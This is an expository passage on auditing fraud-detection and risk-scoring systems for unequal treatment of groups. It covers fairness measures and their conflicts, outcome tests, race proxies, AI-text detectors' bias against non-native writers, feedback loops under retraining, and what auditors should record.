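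False positives matter most because they fall on people who have done nothing wrong, and because there are so many of them. In the payments example, honest customers receive about six in every seven flags. Missed cases can also harm a group, depending on the kind of fraud. In card fraud, the fraudulent payment is on the victim's account, so low recall for older customers means the bank protects them less well. In welfare fraud, low recall for a group means more of its wrongdoers escape detection.

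### Five measures

Auditors mostly use five comparisons between groups. In the table, "bad" refers to true status rather than the system's decision, so every measure except the ratio of flag rates needs labels.

| Measure | What the auditor calculates in each group and compares | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio of flag rates | flagged cases ÷ all cases | Does the system flag one group more often? |
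| False-positive-rate gap | flagged honest cases ÷ all honest cases | Do honest people in one group face more flags? |
| Recall gap | flagged bad cases ÷ all bad cases | Does the system catch more of the bad cases in one group? |
| Outcome test | flagged bad cases ÷ all flagged cases | Are flags on one group right less often? |
| Calibration by group | bad cases with score s ÷ all cases with score s | Does the same score mean the same risk in both groups? |

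The four-fifths rule treats a ratio between two groups' rates as notable if it is below 0.80 (or above 1.25). It comes from American guidance on hiring, which also asks whether the difference could be chance. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, give the usual test. If the two groups have rates s₁ and s₂ and contain n₁ and n₂ people, and p is the rate for both groups together, then

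z = (s₁ − s₂) ÷ √(p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂))

and a z of at least 1.96 in either direction counts as statistically significant.

In hiring, the four-fifths rule compares the shares of applicants who are selected. An auditor who applies it to the shares of people a detection system clears will almost never find a problem. Suppose a system flags 0.4% of honest payments from one group and 0.9% from another. The ratio of the flag rates is 0.44, far below four-fifths, but the ratio of the clearance rates is 99.1 ÷ 99.6, or 0.995.

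### Why the measures conflict

Suppose 0.2% of payments in group A are fraudulent and 0.1% in group B, and that the system has a recall of 80% and a false-positive rate of 0.5% in both. Honest people in the two groups are equally likely to be flagged, and the ratio of flag rates is 0.88, which passes the four-fifths rule. But precision is 24.3% in group A and 13.8% in group B, so the system fails the outcome test.

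Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, shows that this follows from arithmetic. In any group,

false-positive rate = base rate ÷ (1 − base rate) × (1 − precision) ÷ precision × recall

If two groups have different base rates and the same precision, they cannot also have the same recall and the same false-positive rate, unless the system makes no false alarms or catches nothing. The last column of the table shows what happens if the company raises precision in group B to match group A without losing recall.

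| | Group A | Group B, equal error rates | Group B, equal precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud rate | 0.2% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Recall | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| False-positive rate | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.25% |
| Precision | 24.3% | 13.8% | 24.3% |
| Flag rate relative to group A | – | 0.88 | 0.50 |

The system now passes the outcome test, but it flags honest people in group A twice as often as those in group B, and the ratio of flag rates fails the four-fifths rule.

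The best-known dispute concerned COMPAS, a tool that scores American defendants' risk of reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica reported in 2016 that, among defendants who did not reoffend, Black people were nearly twice as likely as white people to have a high-risk rating. Northpointe, which developed the tool, replied that its high-risk ratings were correct about equally often for both groups. Chouldechova examined records of 6,150 defendants and found that both claims were true. Because the recorded reoffending rate was 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white ones, a tool whose high-risk ratings were equally precise for both groups could not also have the same error rates for both.

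Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, prove a similar result for scores without a threshold. They consider three conditions, which are that scores are calibrated in each group, that bad cases have the same average score in both groups, and that honest cases do too. All three can hold only if prediction is perfect or the base rates are equal, and a system can come close to meeting them only if it is close to one of those exceptions.

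Rare fraud is close to the second exception if the auditor subtracts one group's fraud rate from the other's, since 0.2% and 0.1% differ by only a tenth of a percentage point. But a small difference can still matter to honest customers. In the last column of the table, the false-positive rates differ by just a quarter of a point, yet honest customers in one group are flagged twice as often as those in the other.

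Changing the model does not remove the conflict either. *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) tested existing corrections on four standard datasets, none of them about fraud, and found that they reduced unfairness on one measure but increased it on another.

An auditor therefore has to decide which measure matters most. When a system's flags harm people, there is a good case for using the false-positive rate as the main measure and the others as checks. Missed fraud barely affects this rate, but reviewers' mistakes can distort it. If reviewers wrongly confirm more honest cases as fraud in one group, those cases no longer count as false positives, so the group's measured false-positive rate falls and its precision rises. Base rates can be distorted too. An agency that investigates one group more will find more of its fraud, and may then cite the higher recorded rate to justify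 the extra flags.

### The outcome test and infra-marginality

The economist Gary Becker proposed the outcome test in 1957 as a way to detect double standards without knowing everything the decision-maker knew. If police searches of one group find contraband less often, officers may be searching that group on weaker evidence. The test uses only the results of the searches, so it is convenient for fraud teams too.

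But the test can find a double standard where there is none. Suppose analysts investigate every case with at least a 10% chance of fraud, whichever group it comes from. They investigate 200 cases from each group:

| | Cases with a 10% chance | Cases with a 50% chance | Expected precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 100 | 100 | 30% |
| Group B | 180 | 20 | 14% |

Both groups face the same standard, but group A has more cases far above it. A double standard would show up in cases at the margin, but precision averages over all flagged cases. Researchers call this problem infra-marginality.

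Researchers have tried several ways to solve the problem of infra-marginality. Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2016), in *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination*, estimate each group's threshold and risk distribution together. They applied this method to 4.5 million police stops in North Carolina and found that infra-marginality can make the ordinary test misleading in practice. Gaebler and Goel (2024), in *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination*, object that the results are sensitive to the assumed shape of the distributions, which the data alone cannot determine. Other researchers compare decision-makers who were randomly assigned similar cases, but this requires records of who made each decision.

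Another approach is to estimate each person's risk from detailed records and compare people with the same risk. The auditor must be careful about what else to adjust for. *Mitigating Included- and Omitted-Variable Bias in Estimates of Disparate Impact* (2018) gives the example of redlining, where a lender refuses loans in certain neighbourhoods to exclude minorities. An analysis that controls for neighbourhood would find no discrimination, because the lender uses neighbourhood to discriminate.

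Gaebler and Goel's solution combines the outcome test with a comparison of flag rates. If the system flags a group more often and those flags are right less often, they conclude that it holds the group to a lower standard of evidence. The test assumes that as risk increases, a group's share of the cases at each risk level either keeps rising or keeps falling. Under that assumption, if both groups faced the same threshold, the riskier group would be flagged more often and its flags would be right more often, so a group whose flags are more frequent but less often right must face a lower threshold.

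Gaebler and Goel applied the combined test to 2.8 million stops by 56 California police agencies in 2022. It indicated that 33 agencies discriminated against Black people in searches and 32 against Hispanic people, and was inconclusive for nearly all the others. The ordinary outcome test suggested that about a third of the agencies searched white people on weaker evidence than Black people, which conflicts with most other research. In simulations based on real data from lending, education and criminal justice, the combined test was nearly always right when it was conclusive.

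It would be inconclusive in the payments example, because group B has lower precision but also fewer flags. It can also be wrong if one group is much easier to judge than the other. That could well happen at a bank, which knows far more about its long-standing customers than about recent immigrants. And it does not measure how large a double standard is.

Unlike police officers, automated systems record their scores and thresholds, so an auditor can compare precision across groups among cases that scored just above the threshold, where infra-marginality hardly matters. This amounts to checking calibration by group where it affects decisions. It does not cover the analysts who review the flags, whose thresholds nobody records.

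### When nobody recorded the group

Banks usually know their customers' ages, but often not their race or ethnicity. American rules generally bar lenders from asking about race except for mortgages. Auditors there often estimate it with Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which combines a person's surname s with their area g. For each racial group r,

P(r | s, g) = P(r | s) × P(g | r) ÷ the sum of the same product over all groups

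Suppose 60% of people with a certain surname belong to group 1 and 40% to group 2, and a district is home to one in 10,000 members of group 1 and four in 10,000 members of group 2. Multiplying each group's share of the surname by its rate of living in the district gives 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 for group 1 and 0.4 × 4 = 1.6 for group 2. A resident with that surname therefore has a 0.6 ÷ (0.6 + 1.6), or 27%, chance of belonging to group 1. The auditor can assign each person to the most likely group or divide each person among the groups according to these probabilities.

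BISG assumes that surname and area are independent within each racial group, which is doubtful because relatives often live near one another. *STRATA* (2025) cites a study of Florida voters in which BISG misclassified 15.1% of people and missed 99% of those in the "Other" category. It also cites a study of small-business lending in which such errors distorted the measured gap in approvals by up to 43%.

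*How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (Xin, Hooker and Huang, 2026) explains why even a fairly accurate proxy can mislead. Wrong assignments mix the groups, so each group's measured rate becomes a weighted average of the true rates. Suppose the true false-positive rates are 0.9% for a minority and 0.4% for the majority. If 30% of the people labelled as minority belong to the majority, and 5% of those labelled as majority belong to the minority, the auditor will measure rates of 0.75% and 0.425%, a gap of 0.325 percentage points instead of 0.5.

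That calculation assumes that the errors are unrelated to who gets flagged. In practice they may be related, which can make the gap look too large. BISG assigns the highest probabilities to minority members who live in segregated areas. If those areas are poor and the system flags poor people more, the people labelled as minority will be flagged more often than the minority as a whole. Two studies of mortgages found that BISG exaggerated disparities, while later work on lending found that it could also understate them. Xin and colleagues found errors in both directions when they linked North Carolina voters' self-reported race to car insurance premiums. A better proxy does not necessarily help. *Observing Context Improves Disparity Estimation when Race is Unobserved* (2024) notes that accurate predictions of race need not give accurate estimates of disparity.

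Kallus, Mao and Zhou (2019) prove in *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination* that proxies cannot determine the exact size of a disparity except under unrealistically strong conditions. One dataset links surnames and areas to decisions, another links them to race, and many different disparities are consistent with both. They calculate the narrowest range that contains every possible value, which an auditor can report instead of a single figure. If the whole range lies on one side of zero, the disparity is real whatever the missing data would show.

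The range is very wide when flags are rare. Suppose 90% of the honest customers in an area belong to group 1 and 10% to group 2, and the system flags 1% of all honest customers there. If everyone flagged belongs to group 1, group 1's false-positive rate is 1.1% and group 2's is zero. If everyone flagged belongs to group 2, group 2's rate is 10% and group 1's is zero. Kallus and colleagues can narrow the range with stronger proxies or extra assumptions, for example that rates change smoothly from one kind of person to another. For a system that flags one honest payment in 200, an auditor will probably need such assumptions to conclude anything, and should state them.

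### Averages, small groups and intersections

An auditor with complete data on race can still miss a disparity by pooling too many decisions. Bommasani and colleagues studied pymetrics, a company whose software scores job applicants on how they play online games. They analysed 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers from 2018 to 2022. The software recommended 58.3% of white applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.90, which passes the four-fifths rule.

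Bommasani and colleagues then separately tested each position where at least 30 applicants had reported their race. For Black applicants, 17.6% of positions had a ratio below 0.80 and a statistically significant difference. Correcting for the number of tests lowered this to 10.6%, and these positions received more than a quarter of all applications from Black people. For Asian applicants, 5.3% of positions failed, and these received 14.7% of applications from Asian people. Even grouping positions by occupation hid nearly all of these gaps.

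About 60% of applicants had no recorded race, so Bommasani and colleagues expect that they undercounted the failures. But they compared each group with the group that did best at that position, which makes a chance difference somewhat more likely to look significant. They also had no independent measure of how well applicants would have done the job. A bank's equivalent of a position is a single model, product or payment channel, and an auditor should calculate the ratios for each.

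Pooling can also hide gaps at individual stages. *Applied and Filtered* (2026) audits Barcelona Activa, a public employment agency. Women made up 51.5% of registrants and 49.8% of hires, a difference that was not statistically significant. But for jobs with mid-level salaries, the shortlisting ratio was 0.786. The study argues that the type of audit New York City requires for hiring software would have missed this gap. It cites earlier research that found only 5% of 391 employers subject to that law had posted an audit, and 96% of the posted audits reported ratios above 0.80. In fraud detection, two groups could have equal account closure rates because analysts clear more false alarms in one group, but people in that group would still have had their payments delayed.

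Splitting the data into small groups makes error rates harder to measure. If a group makes 1,000 honest payments and the false-positive rate is 0.5%, the auditor should expect five false alarms. Chance alone will produce fewer than four or more than six about half the time, so a group that the system treats the same as everyone else will breach the four-fifths rule in about half of all audits. With 100,000 honest payments, this would almost never happen. Recall is much harder to measure, since 1,000 payments contain only one or two frauds.

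The problem is worst for intersections of groups, such as older women or young men from one ethnic group. An auditor who checks age and gender separately can miss a large disparity, as these invented false-positive rates for four groups of equal size show.

| | Younger | Older | Both ages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 0.2% | 0.8% | 0.5% |
| Men | 0.8% | 0.2% | 0.5% |
| Both genders | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% |

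Two genders, five age bands and six ethnic groups make 60 intersections, and many will be too small to test in a single month. The auditor can pool several months of data and correct for the number of tests. Bommasani and colleagues used the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of reported gaps that are false. It is less strict than the Bonferroni correction, so it misses fewer real gaps.

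*Multiple Attribute Fairness* (2022) sets a separate threshold for each country in online fraud detection, to try to equalise error rates across many groups at once. Earlier methods compared one country with all the others. Separate thresholds can reduce a gap in error rates, but they treat people differently because of their group, which may itself be unlawful.

### Studies of fraud models

Kamalaruban and colleagues describe their study as the first published bias audit of models that detect transaction fraud. They trained models on two artificial datasets, Sparkov (1,000 cardholders) and IBMCard (2,000 cardholders). They set the threshold so that the model raised five false alarms for every fraud it caught, then compared results for men and women, treating any gap above 0.05 as significant.

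By simple subtraction, the gaps in false-positive rate and precision were below 0.05. They exceeded it once Kamalaruban and colleagues divided each gap by the larger of the two rates:

normalised gap = |rate for men − rate for women| ÷ the larger rate

The first result was nearly inevitable for false-positive rates, because the rates cannot differ by more than 0.05 if a system flags fewer than 5% of honest payments in each group. Rates of 0.4% and 0.9%, for example, give a gap of 0.005 by subtraction and 0.56 after normalisation. However, a limit of 0.05 is strict for the normalised gap. Rates of 0.50% and 0.53% are enough to exceed it, while the four-fifths rule corresponds to a limit of 0.20.

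Recall showed no significant gap at this shared threshold. Kamalaruban and colleagues then gave men and women separate thresholds, so that each group had the same number of false alarms per fraud caught and therefore the same precision. On IBMCard, this created a significant recall gap at the same five-to-one ratio, as one would expect from Chouldechova's formula, because the fraud rates for men and women in that dataset differed by about 10%.

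Removing gender from the model's inputs did not help, probably because other features, such as spending patterns, revealed it. Kamalaruban and colleagues also measured the share of fraudulent money that the model caught, because a system can catch the same number of frauds in both groups but miss the expensive ones in one group. They recommend measuring effects on each cardholder as well as each transaction. Ten false alarms spread across ten customers are a minor nuisance, but a customer who gets all ten may leave.

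Simulators generated both datasets, so the size of these gaps is weak evidence of how real banks treat men and women. The Bank Account Fraud datasets are closer to real data. For *Turning the Tables*, Jesus, Pombal and colleagues (2022) took a bank's records of online account applications, added noise for privacy, and trained a generator on them to produce six datasets of a million artificial applications each. In the base version, about 0.9% of applications from people aged 50 or under are fraudulent, compared with 1.8% from older people. Jesus and colleagues suggest that thieves may prefer to impersonate older people because banks give older people more credit.

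Researchers trained 100 models without any fairness correction and set each model's threshold to give an overall false-positive rate of 5%. Among the models that caught the most fraud, the younger group's false-positive rate was about 0.3 times the older group's. Given the group sizes, this means these models flagged roughly 3% of honest younger applicants and 11% of honest older ones. The older group's rate was higher because the fraudsters had chosen to pose as older applicants.

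The difference in fraud rates does not fully explain this. Compared with the base version of the data, many models were fairer on a version with equal fraud rates across groups, but no less fair on a version where one group's fraud rate was about five times the other's.

Later researchers have used these datasets to test corrections. *GFLC* (2025) tries to repair biased labels before training. *Efficient and Interpretable Transformer for Counterfactual Fairness* (2026) trains models to give the same score to two applicants who differ only in age. In one type of model, this reduced age bias on every measure, but a significant amount remained. A new type of model did much better with little loss in performance, although it does not guarantee equal error rates for the two age groups. Older and younger applicants also differ in income, address history and much else, so a model that ignores age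 can still flag older people more often.

### AI-text detectors and non-native writers

Detectors of AI-written text are a well-known example of unequal false positives. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) describes a 2023 study in which Liang and colleagues tested seven detectors on essays written by people. The detectors wrongly flagged more than half of the essays from TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers, but were almost always right about essays by American eighth-graders. This is probably because many detectors treat predictable wording as a sign of AI, and people writing in a second language tend to use a smaller vocabulary. When Liang and colleagues had ChatGPT enrich the wording of the TOEFL essays, the detectors flagged far fewer of them. Simplifying the American essays led the detectors to flag more of them.

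According to *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026), Turnitin, which sells a detector to universities, later reported that the detector's false-positive rates for native and non-native writers differed significantly only in texts shorter than its recommended minimum of 300 words. This is the company's account of its own product, but short texts plausibly give a detector too little evidence.

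Park, Jeong and Kim (2026) ran a much larger test in *Style as a Confound*. They applied 13 open detectors to manuscripts that non-native writers had sent to an editing service, before and after a professional edited each one. The table shows how often five of the detectors flagged the 104,752 manuscripts from 2018 to 2022, nearly all of which predate ChatGPT.

| Detector | Original | Edited |
|---|---|---|
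| Binoculars | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| MAGE | 16.7% | 7.6% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 25.2% | 31.6% |
| RADAR | 88.3% | 86.4% |
| Log-rank | 100.0% | 100.0% |

The author and content stayed the same, so changes in style alone altered the results, and the direction of the effect varied by detector. A writer who pays for editing to avoid suspicion might therefore attract more suspicion.

These figures do not show whether the gap that Liang and colleagues found still exists, because Park and colleagues had no texts by native writers for comparison. A detector that flags every manuscript is useless, but it may flag native writers' work just as often. Park and colleagues also tested no AI-written texts, so Binoculars' low false-positive rate could mean either that it is accurate or that it rarely flags anything. They applied one fixed cut-off to all 13 detectors after converting their scores to a common scale,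 so a different cut-off could change the rates considerably.

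## How group disparities shift as tactics and models change

Retraining a model against a new tactic can restore its accuracy but also create a disparity. In the payments example, suppose one group makes 10% of the payments, and the system at first flags 0.5% of honest payments in every group. Fraudsters then disguise 80 payments a month that the system used to catch, making them look like a kind of payment that only this group makes, perhaps transfers to relatives abroad. The company notices the losses and retrains the model. The new model flags every payment that fits the pattern, so it catches the 80 frauds but also flags 500 honest payments from this group.

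| | At launch | After the disguise | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 80% | 72% | 80% |
| False-positive rate, the group | 0.50% | 0.50% | 1.00% |
| False-positive rate, everyone else | 0.50% | 0.50% | 0.50% |
| False-positive rate, overall | 0.50% | 0.50% | 0.55% |

After this repair, honest members of the group are flagged twice as often as everyone else. Someone who tracks only accuracy would miss the disparity, because recall is back to 80% and the overall false-positive rate has risen only a quarter as much as it did with December shopping in the earlier example. An outcome test would not reveal it either, because 80 of the 580 new flags are correct, or 13.8%, the same precision the system had at launch.

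False-positive rates and recall can change for different reasons, which matters for the timing of audits. Disguised fraud leaves false-positive rates unchanged, so a gap in them between groups opens only when honest people change their habits or when the organisation responds to the fraud with a new model, a new rule or a lower threshold. A new tactic, however, can lower recall for one group overnight.

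### Imitating an honest group

*Prisoners of Their Own Devices* and a companion study, *Understanding Unfairness in Fraud Detection through Model and Data Bias Interactions*, used more than 500,000 real bank account applications to test the effects of fraudsters imitating honest applicants. The companion study split applicants into two invented groups of equal size with equal fraud rates. It then added two artificial features that separated fraudulent from honest applications in only the first group, as if the second group's fraudsters were better at blending in. The models flagged more honest people in the second group and also missed more of its fraud.

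Looking at false positives and recall together can help an auditor find the cause of a gap. When a group has more fraud, models tend to flag more of its honest members but miss less of its fraud. If false positives rise and recall falls in the same group, imitation is the likelier explanation. Hiding group membership from the models widened the false-positive gap, probably because a model given that information can learn to ignore the two features where they mean little.

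*Prisoners of Their Own Devices* (Pombal, Saleiro and colleagues, 2022) simulates fraudsters who adapt after a model is trained. Two extra features helped to identify one group's fraud in the training data but were useless in the test data. The five best of 50 models then caught less fraud and treated the groups less equally. They also did worse than models trained without the extra features, because they had relied on those features and made too little use of weaker but more durable signs of fraud. The simulation presumably changed honest applicants' features too, since a fixed model's false-positive rates depend only on honest applicants and cannot change through fraudsters' disguises alone. It therefore represents a broader shift than adaptation by fraudsters.

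### Retraining on the system's own findings

Selective labels can increase scrutiny where it is already concentrated. In 2016 Lum and Isaac simulated this with PredPol, software that directs police patrols. As Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) describe in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, the simulation combined Oakland's records of drug crime with estimates of actual drug use from public health surveys. PredPol kept sending officers back to the same neighbourhoods, and its predictions moved far from the estimated crime rates.

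Ensign and colleagues explain the loop with an urn. One officer covers two neighbourhoods, A and B, and the urn holds one ball for each recorded crime, coloured by neighbourhood. Every day the force draws a ball, sends the officer to the matching neighbourhood and puts the ball back. If the officer finds a crime, the force adds another ball of the same colour.

If crime is equally common in both places, the urn never reveals this. Starting from one ball of each colour, B's long-run share is equally likely to be anything from 0% to 100%. If officers find crime on 10% of visits to A and 11% of visits to B, and b is B's current share of the balls, then

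B's expected share of new balls = 0.11b ÷ (0.11b + 0.10(1 − b))

At b = 60% this is 62.3%. It exceeds b whenever the urn contains both A and B, so B's share tends to rise. Ensign and colleagues prove that the share eventually approaches 100%, but this can take a very long time. If the counts start equal and grow at their average rates, B's share would reach 90% only after A's count had grown about 3.5 billion-fold.

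The feedback loop runs much faster when the areas differ more and the model discards old data sooner. For Oakland, Ensign and colleagues compared the two areas with the most recorded incidents, which had an estimated 3.69 and 2.82 drug incidents a day. They gave each ball in their urn model a 1% daily chance of disappearing. Based on its share of incidents, the busier area should have received 56.7% of patrols, but its share of patrols rose to 100% over 1,000 simulated days.

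Residents' crime reports weaken the feedback loop because they do not depend on where officers patrol. When reports and officers' discoveries count equally, Ensign and colleagues' formula gives the busier Oakland area about 60% of patrols, much closer to 56.7%. Card fraud resembles this milder case because victims report it, while welfare fraud and money laundering are closer to a loop without such reports.

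The remedy is to give less weight to incidents found in areas that police were more likely to visit. If police go to A nine days in ten, they count only one in ten of the incidents they discover in A and nine in ten of those in B. This is a version of the Horvitz–Thompson weighting that auditors use for random samples. In simulations, it brought PredPol's predictions back to around the right ratio, but they remained noisy. The method assumes that officers find crime at its true rate wherever they go. If they record offences in one area that they would overlook in another, the weights cannot correct for the difference.

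Pombal and colleagues found a similar loop in the bank-account data. They retrained a model four times, a month apart, and treated every application that earlier models had flagged as a confirmed fraud. They set the threshold aiming to keep the false-positive rate at 5%. Measured against the true labels, the rate for older applicants rose from 8% to 30%, and the gap between older and younger applicants widened. The bank would not have noticed, because these false alarms were labeled as fraud in its records.

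The true gap in false-positive rates still tended to widen when separate thresholds were set to equalise the two groups' recorded rates. Discarding older training data brought the recorded and true rates closer but made the disparity larger. Treating every flag as a fraud is an extreme assumption, and a bank whose analysts clear most false alarms should see a weaker effect. Wrong labels do not always hurt the group they concern. In the companion study, relabelling some of one group's frauds as honest, until both groups appeared to commit fraud at the same rate, tended to equalise their error rates.

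### Emergency rules

When investigators write rules by hand to catch a new tactic, they have to rely on signs that are easy to see, and an honest group may show the same signs. *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (Milli, Miller and colleagues, 2018) gives an example from hiring. Careless applicants make grammatical errors, but so do careful applicants writing in a second language, so an error is weaker evidence of carelessness in their case.

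The same thing could happen on an online marketplace. Suppose 1% of new sellers are fraudsters, whatever their first language, and 60% of the fraudsters post descriptions full of errors, as do 2% of honest native speakers and 20% of honest non-native speakers. A rule that flags such descriptions has a precision of 23% for native speakers and 3% for non-native speakers, and it flags honest non-native speakers ten times as often as honest native speakers. If non-native speakers make up a tenth of honest sellers, they receive more than half of the false alarms.

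An outcome test would reveal this problem, unlike the one with the disguised transfers. But someone has to test the rule separately, because its flags may be a small part of the total. The rule may also stay in place after the tactic changes. Fraudsters can hire a translator or use a chatbot within days. The rule then catches mainly honest people, and its flags may still become training labels for the next model. An expiry date would force the team to check the rule's results before renewing it.

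### Unequal costs of adapting

Honest people adapt to detection systems too, for example by finding extra documents or avoiding payments that tend to be flagged. Milli and colleagues define the social burden of a classifier as the average cost that people who deserve a good decision must bear to get one. They prove that this burden rises when an organisation tightens its threshold to gain accuracy against people who game the classifier.

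The gap in burden between groups also grows. Suppose honest customers in two groups all need 10 more points to pass an identity check, and each point costs £1 in time and paperwork in one group and £3 in the other. If the bank raises the pass mark by 10 points, the cost of passing rises from £10 to £20 in the first group and from £30 to £60 in the second. The gap doubles from £20 to £40, although everyone faces the same pass mark.

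The gap in burden between groups can also grow when both face the same costs, if one group's deserving members start further from the threshold. Milli and colleagues examined 301,536 American credit scores and found that Black borrowers who repaid their loans tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who repaid theirs. Raising the lending threshold therefore widened the gap in burden at every cost per point they tried. They assumed those costs rather than measuring them, so the study supports the direction of the effect but not its size.

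Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan (2018) show in *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation* that a system also makes wrong decisions when manipulation is harder for one group than for another. Suppose people with a true score of at least 50 deserve to pass. Members of group A will raise their score by up to 20 points to pass, but members of group B will raise theirs by only up to 10, because it is harder for them. A pass mark of 70 gives the right result for everyone in group A but rejects members of group B with true scores between 50 and 60. A pass mark of 60 gives the right result for group B but passes members of group A with true scores between 40 and 50. Any pass mark between 60 and 70 leads to both errors.

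Hu and colleagues find that subsidising the group with higher costs can leave both groups worse off, because the organisation changes its rule in response. This is a theoretical possibility in a model where everyone knows the rule and responds perfectly.

*Addressing Strategic Manipulation Disparities in Fair Classification* (2022) shows that a system can accept equal shares of two groups even though members of one have to do more to be accepted. Ordinary fairness measures can miss this difference. An auditor can look for it by comparing how many documents each group has to supply, how long its members wait and how many give up.

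### Whether fairness survives a shift

Some fairness measures change even when the system treats honest people as before. Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift*, study label shift within groups, where the fraud rate changes but fraudulent and honest cases each look the same as before. Flag rates and precision then change, while false-positive rates and recall stay the same.

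In the earlier example of two groups with fraud rates of 0.2% and 0.1%, the ratio of flag rates was 0.88, which passes the four-fifths rule. If fraud in the first group doubles to 0.4% and nothing changes for honest customers in either group, the ratio falls to 0.71, which fails the rule, and the precision gap grows from about 10 percentage points to 25.

Asiaee and Aryan prove that a useful model with fixed thresholds cannot keep two groups' flag rates equal when their fraud rates change, unless those changes are in one exact proportion. In their simulations, the gap in flag rates grew from almost zero to more than 0.2 while the gap in error rates stayed at about 0.03. Their method corrects the flag rates without new labels by estimating each group's new base rate and resetting its threshold. On census data, this cut one gap from 0.189 to 0.013 and lowered accuracy from 84.6% to 82.1%. But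 in a simulation, equalising flag rates raised the gap in error rates from 0.029 to about 0.15. Like other label-shift corrections, the method fails if fraudsters disguise their cases.

The longest test on real data comes from medicine, where nobody is trying to evade the model. In *Emerging algorithmic bias*, Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025) trained models on 2013 data to predict death, readmission and pneumonia after surgery at American veterans' hospitals. They measured the gaps by race and sex every quarter from 2014 to 2023, using 1.57 million operations. They left one version of each model unchanged, while a monitoring system recalibrated the other whenever its predictions became less accurate for patients as a whole, which happened two to six times per model.

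At the outset, women had lower false-positive rates than men in all three models, and the gap grew in all three frozen versions. Recalibration had a different effect each time:

| Model | Gap in false-positive rates between women and men after recalibration |
|---|---|
| Readmission | Returned to about its original size |
| Death | Grew less than in the frozen model |
| Pneumonia | Grew about as much as in the frozen model |

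For pneumonia, false-positive rates also rose faster for Black patients than for white patients. Recalibration improved the model for both groups but did not close the gap. The frozen pneumonia model's predicted risks became less accurate for men, which narrowed the gap between men and women and made the model look fairer. Recalibration helped men more and widened the gap again. Davis and colleagues suggest this was because the data contained ten times as many men, so men's results dominated the decision on when and how to update.

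So updating for accuracy can also narrow a disparity, and an organisation does not always have to choose between accuracy and fairness. But hospitals learn about deaths and readmissions whatever the model predicted. Where labels depend on the system's own flags, as in Pombal and colleagues' experiment, regular updating can widen a gap.

Correcting group disparities directly also has mixed results. Narla (2026), in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, set separate thresholds for each group in eight evaluations, including lending, criminal justice and health care. The correction reduced the disparity in 9 of 14 cases where the gap in flag rates was above 0.2, but increased it in 3 of 4 cases where the gap was below 0.05. The five failures in the large-gap cases disappeared when Narla either excluded very small groups or chose the thresholds on separate data,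 which suggests the correction was fitting noise. Narla only simulated later drift, so the study does not show how long a successful correction lasts in practice.

*Fair and Explainable Credit-Scoring under Concept Drift* (2025) reports a more encouraging result for corrections that continue after launch. The gap in approval rates between racial groups varied from about 0.01 to 0.03 across test years and was largest under simulated recession conditions. Recalibrating by group as the data changed lowered the average gap by 0.026 without reducing AUC. By contrast, a welfare-fraud model that Amsterdam had corrected before its live pilot developed new disparities during the pilot.

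### What to record at each audit

A time series of disparities needs enough detail to show why a gap changed. The table continues the example from the start of this section. In May, the company raises the threshold to reduce its analysts' workload.

| Month | Model version | Threshold | False-positive rate, the group | False-positive rate, everyone else | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
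| March | 1 | 0.90 | 0.50% | 0.50% | 1.00 (0.91 to 1.10) |
| April | 2 | 0.90 | 1.00% | 0.50% | 2.00 (1.87 to 2.14) |
| May | 2 | 0.93 | 0.70% | 0.35% | 2.00 (1.84 to 2.17) |

By May the overall false-positive rate is 0.39%, lower than in March, but honest members of the group are still flagged at twice the rate of other honest customers. The gap appeared with the April model release. To confirm the cause, the company can also run version 1 on April's payments. If version 1 gives a ratio near 1.00, the new model created the gap. If it also gives 2.00, honest customers' behaviour has changed.

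The record should include the threshold, because changing it can change a disparity even if the model stays the same. In the simulated card data that Kamalaruban and colleagues used, gaps between men and women in the share of fraud caught became significant at stricter thresholds. The record should also list every hand-written rule in force, with its start and end dates.

Each flag should include the type of fraud it was meant to catch. The auditor can then sort false alarms by the type the system suspected, even though honest payments have no fraud type. In the example, all 500 extra false alarms in April would fall under one type, which would point the auditor to the disguised transfers. Base rates for each group and fraud type also help show whether a change in flag rates or precision reflects a change in the amount of fraud. Each base rate needs the date on which the auditor counted the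 labels, since recent frauds may still be missing.

The confidence interval shows how much of a change in a group disparity could be due to chance, and it is much wider for small groups. In *Understanding Unfairness in Fraud Detection through Model and Data Bias Interactions*, models treated two randomly assigned groups equally on average, but when one group made up only 1% of applicants, some samples showed large disparities in its favour and others large disparities against it. An auditor who checks the disparity every month should use a sequential test. For small groups, the auditor should also pool several months of data, but never combine data from before and after a change of model or threshold.

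## Audit rules for credit scoring

Lenders have audited their scoring models for longer than most organisations that run detection systems have audited theirs. A credit-scoring model estimates the chance that an applicant will default, and the lender rejects applicants whose estimated risk is too high. A rejection corresponds to a flag in a detection system, so a false positive is a rejected applicant who would have repaid.

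Audits began early in lending partly because lenders learn within a year or a few years whether the people they accepted repaid, though not whether the people they rejected would have. The other reason is the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), which has prohibited American lenders from discriminating by sex or marital status since 1974. Congress added race, religion, national origin, age and other grounds in 1976.

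The law also gives lenders a direct reason to check for drift. ECOA lets them use an applicant's age in a scoring system if the system is "demonstrably and statistically sound". Under the definition in the Code of Federal Regulations (2014), a lender has to revalidate such a system periodically and adjust it to keep it predictive.

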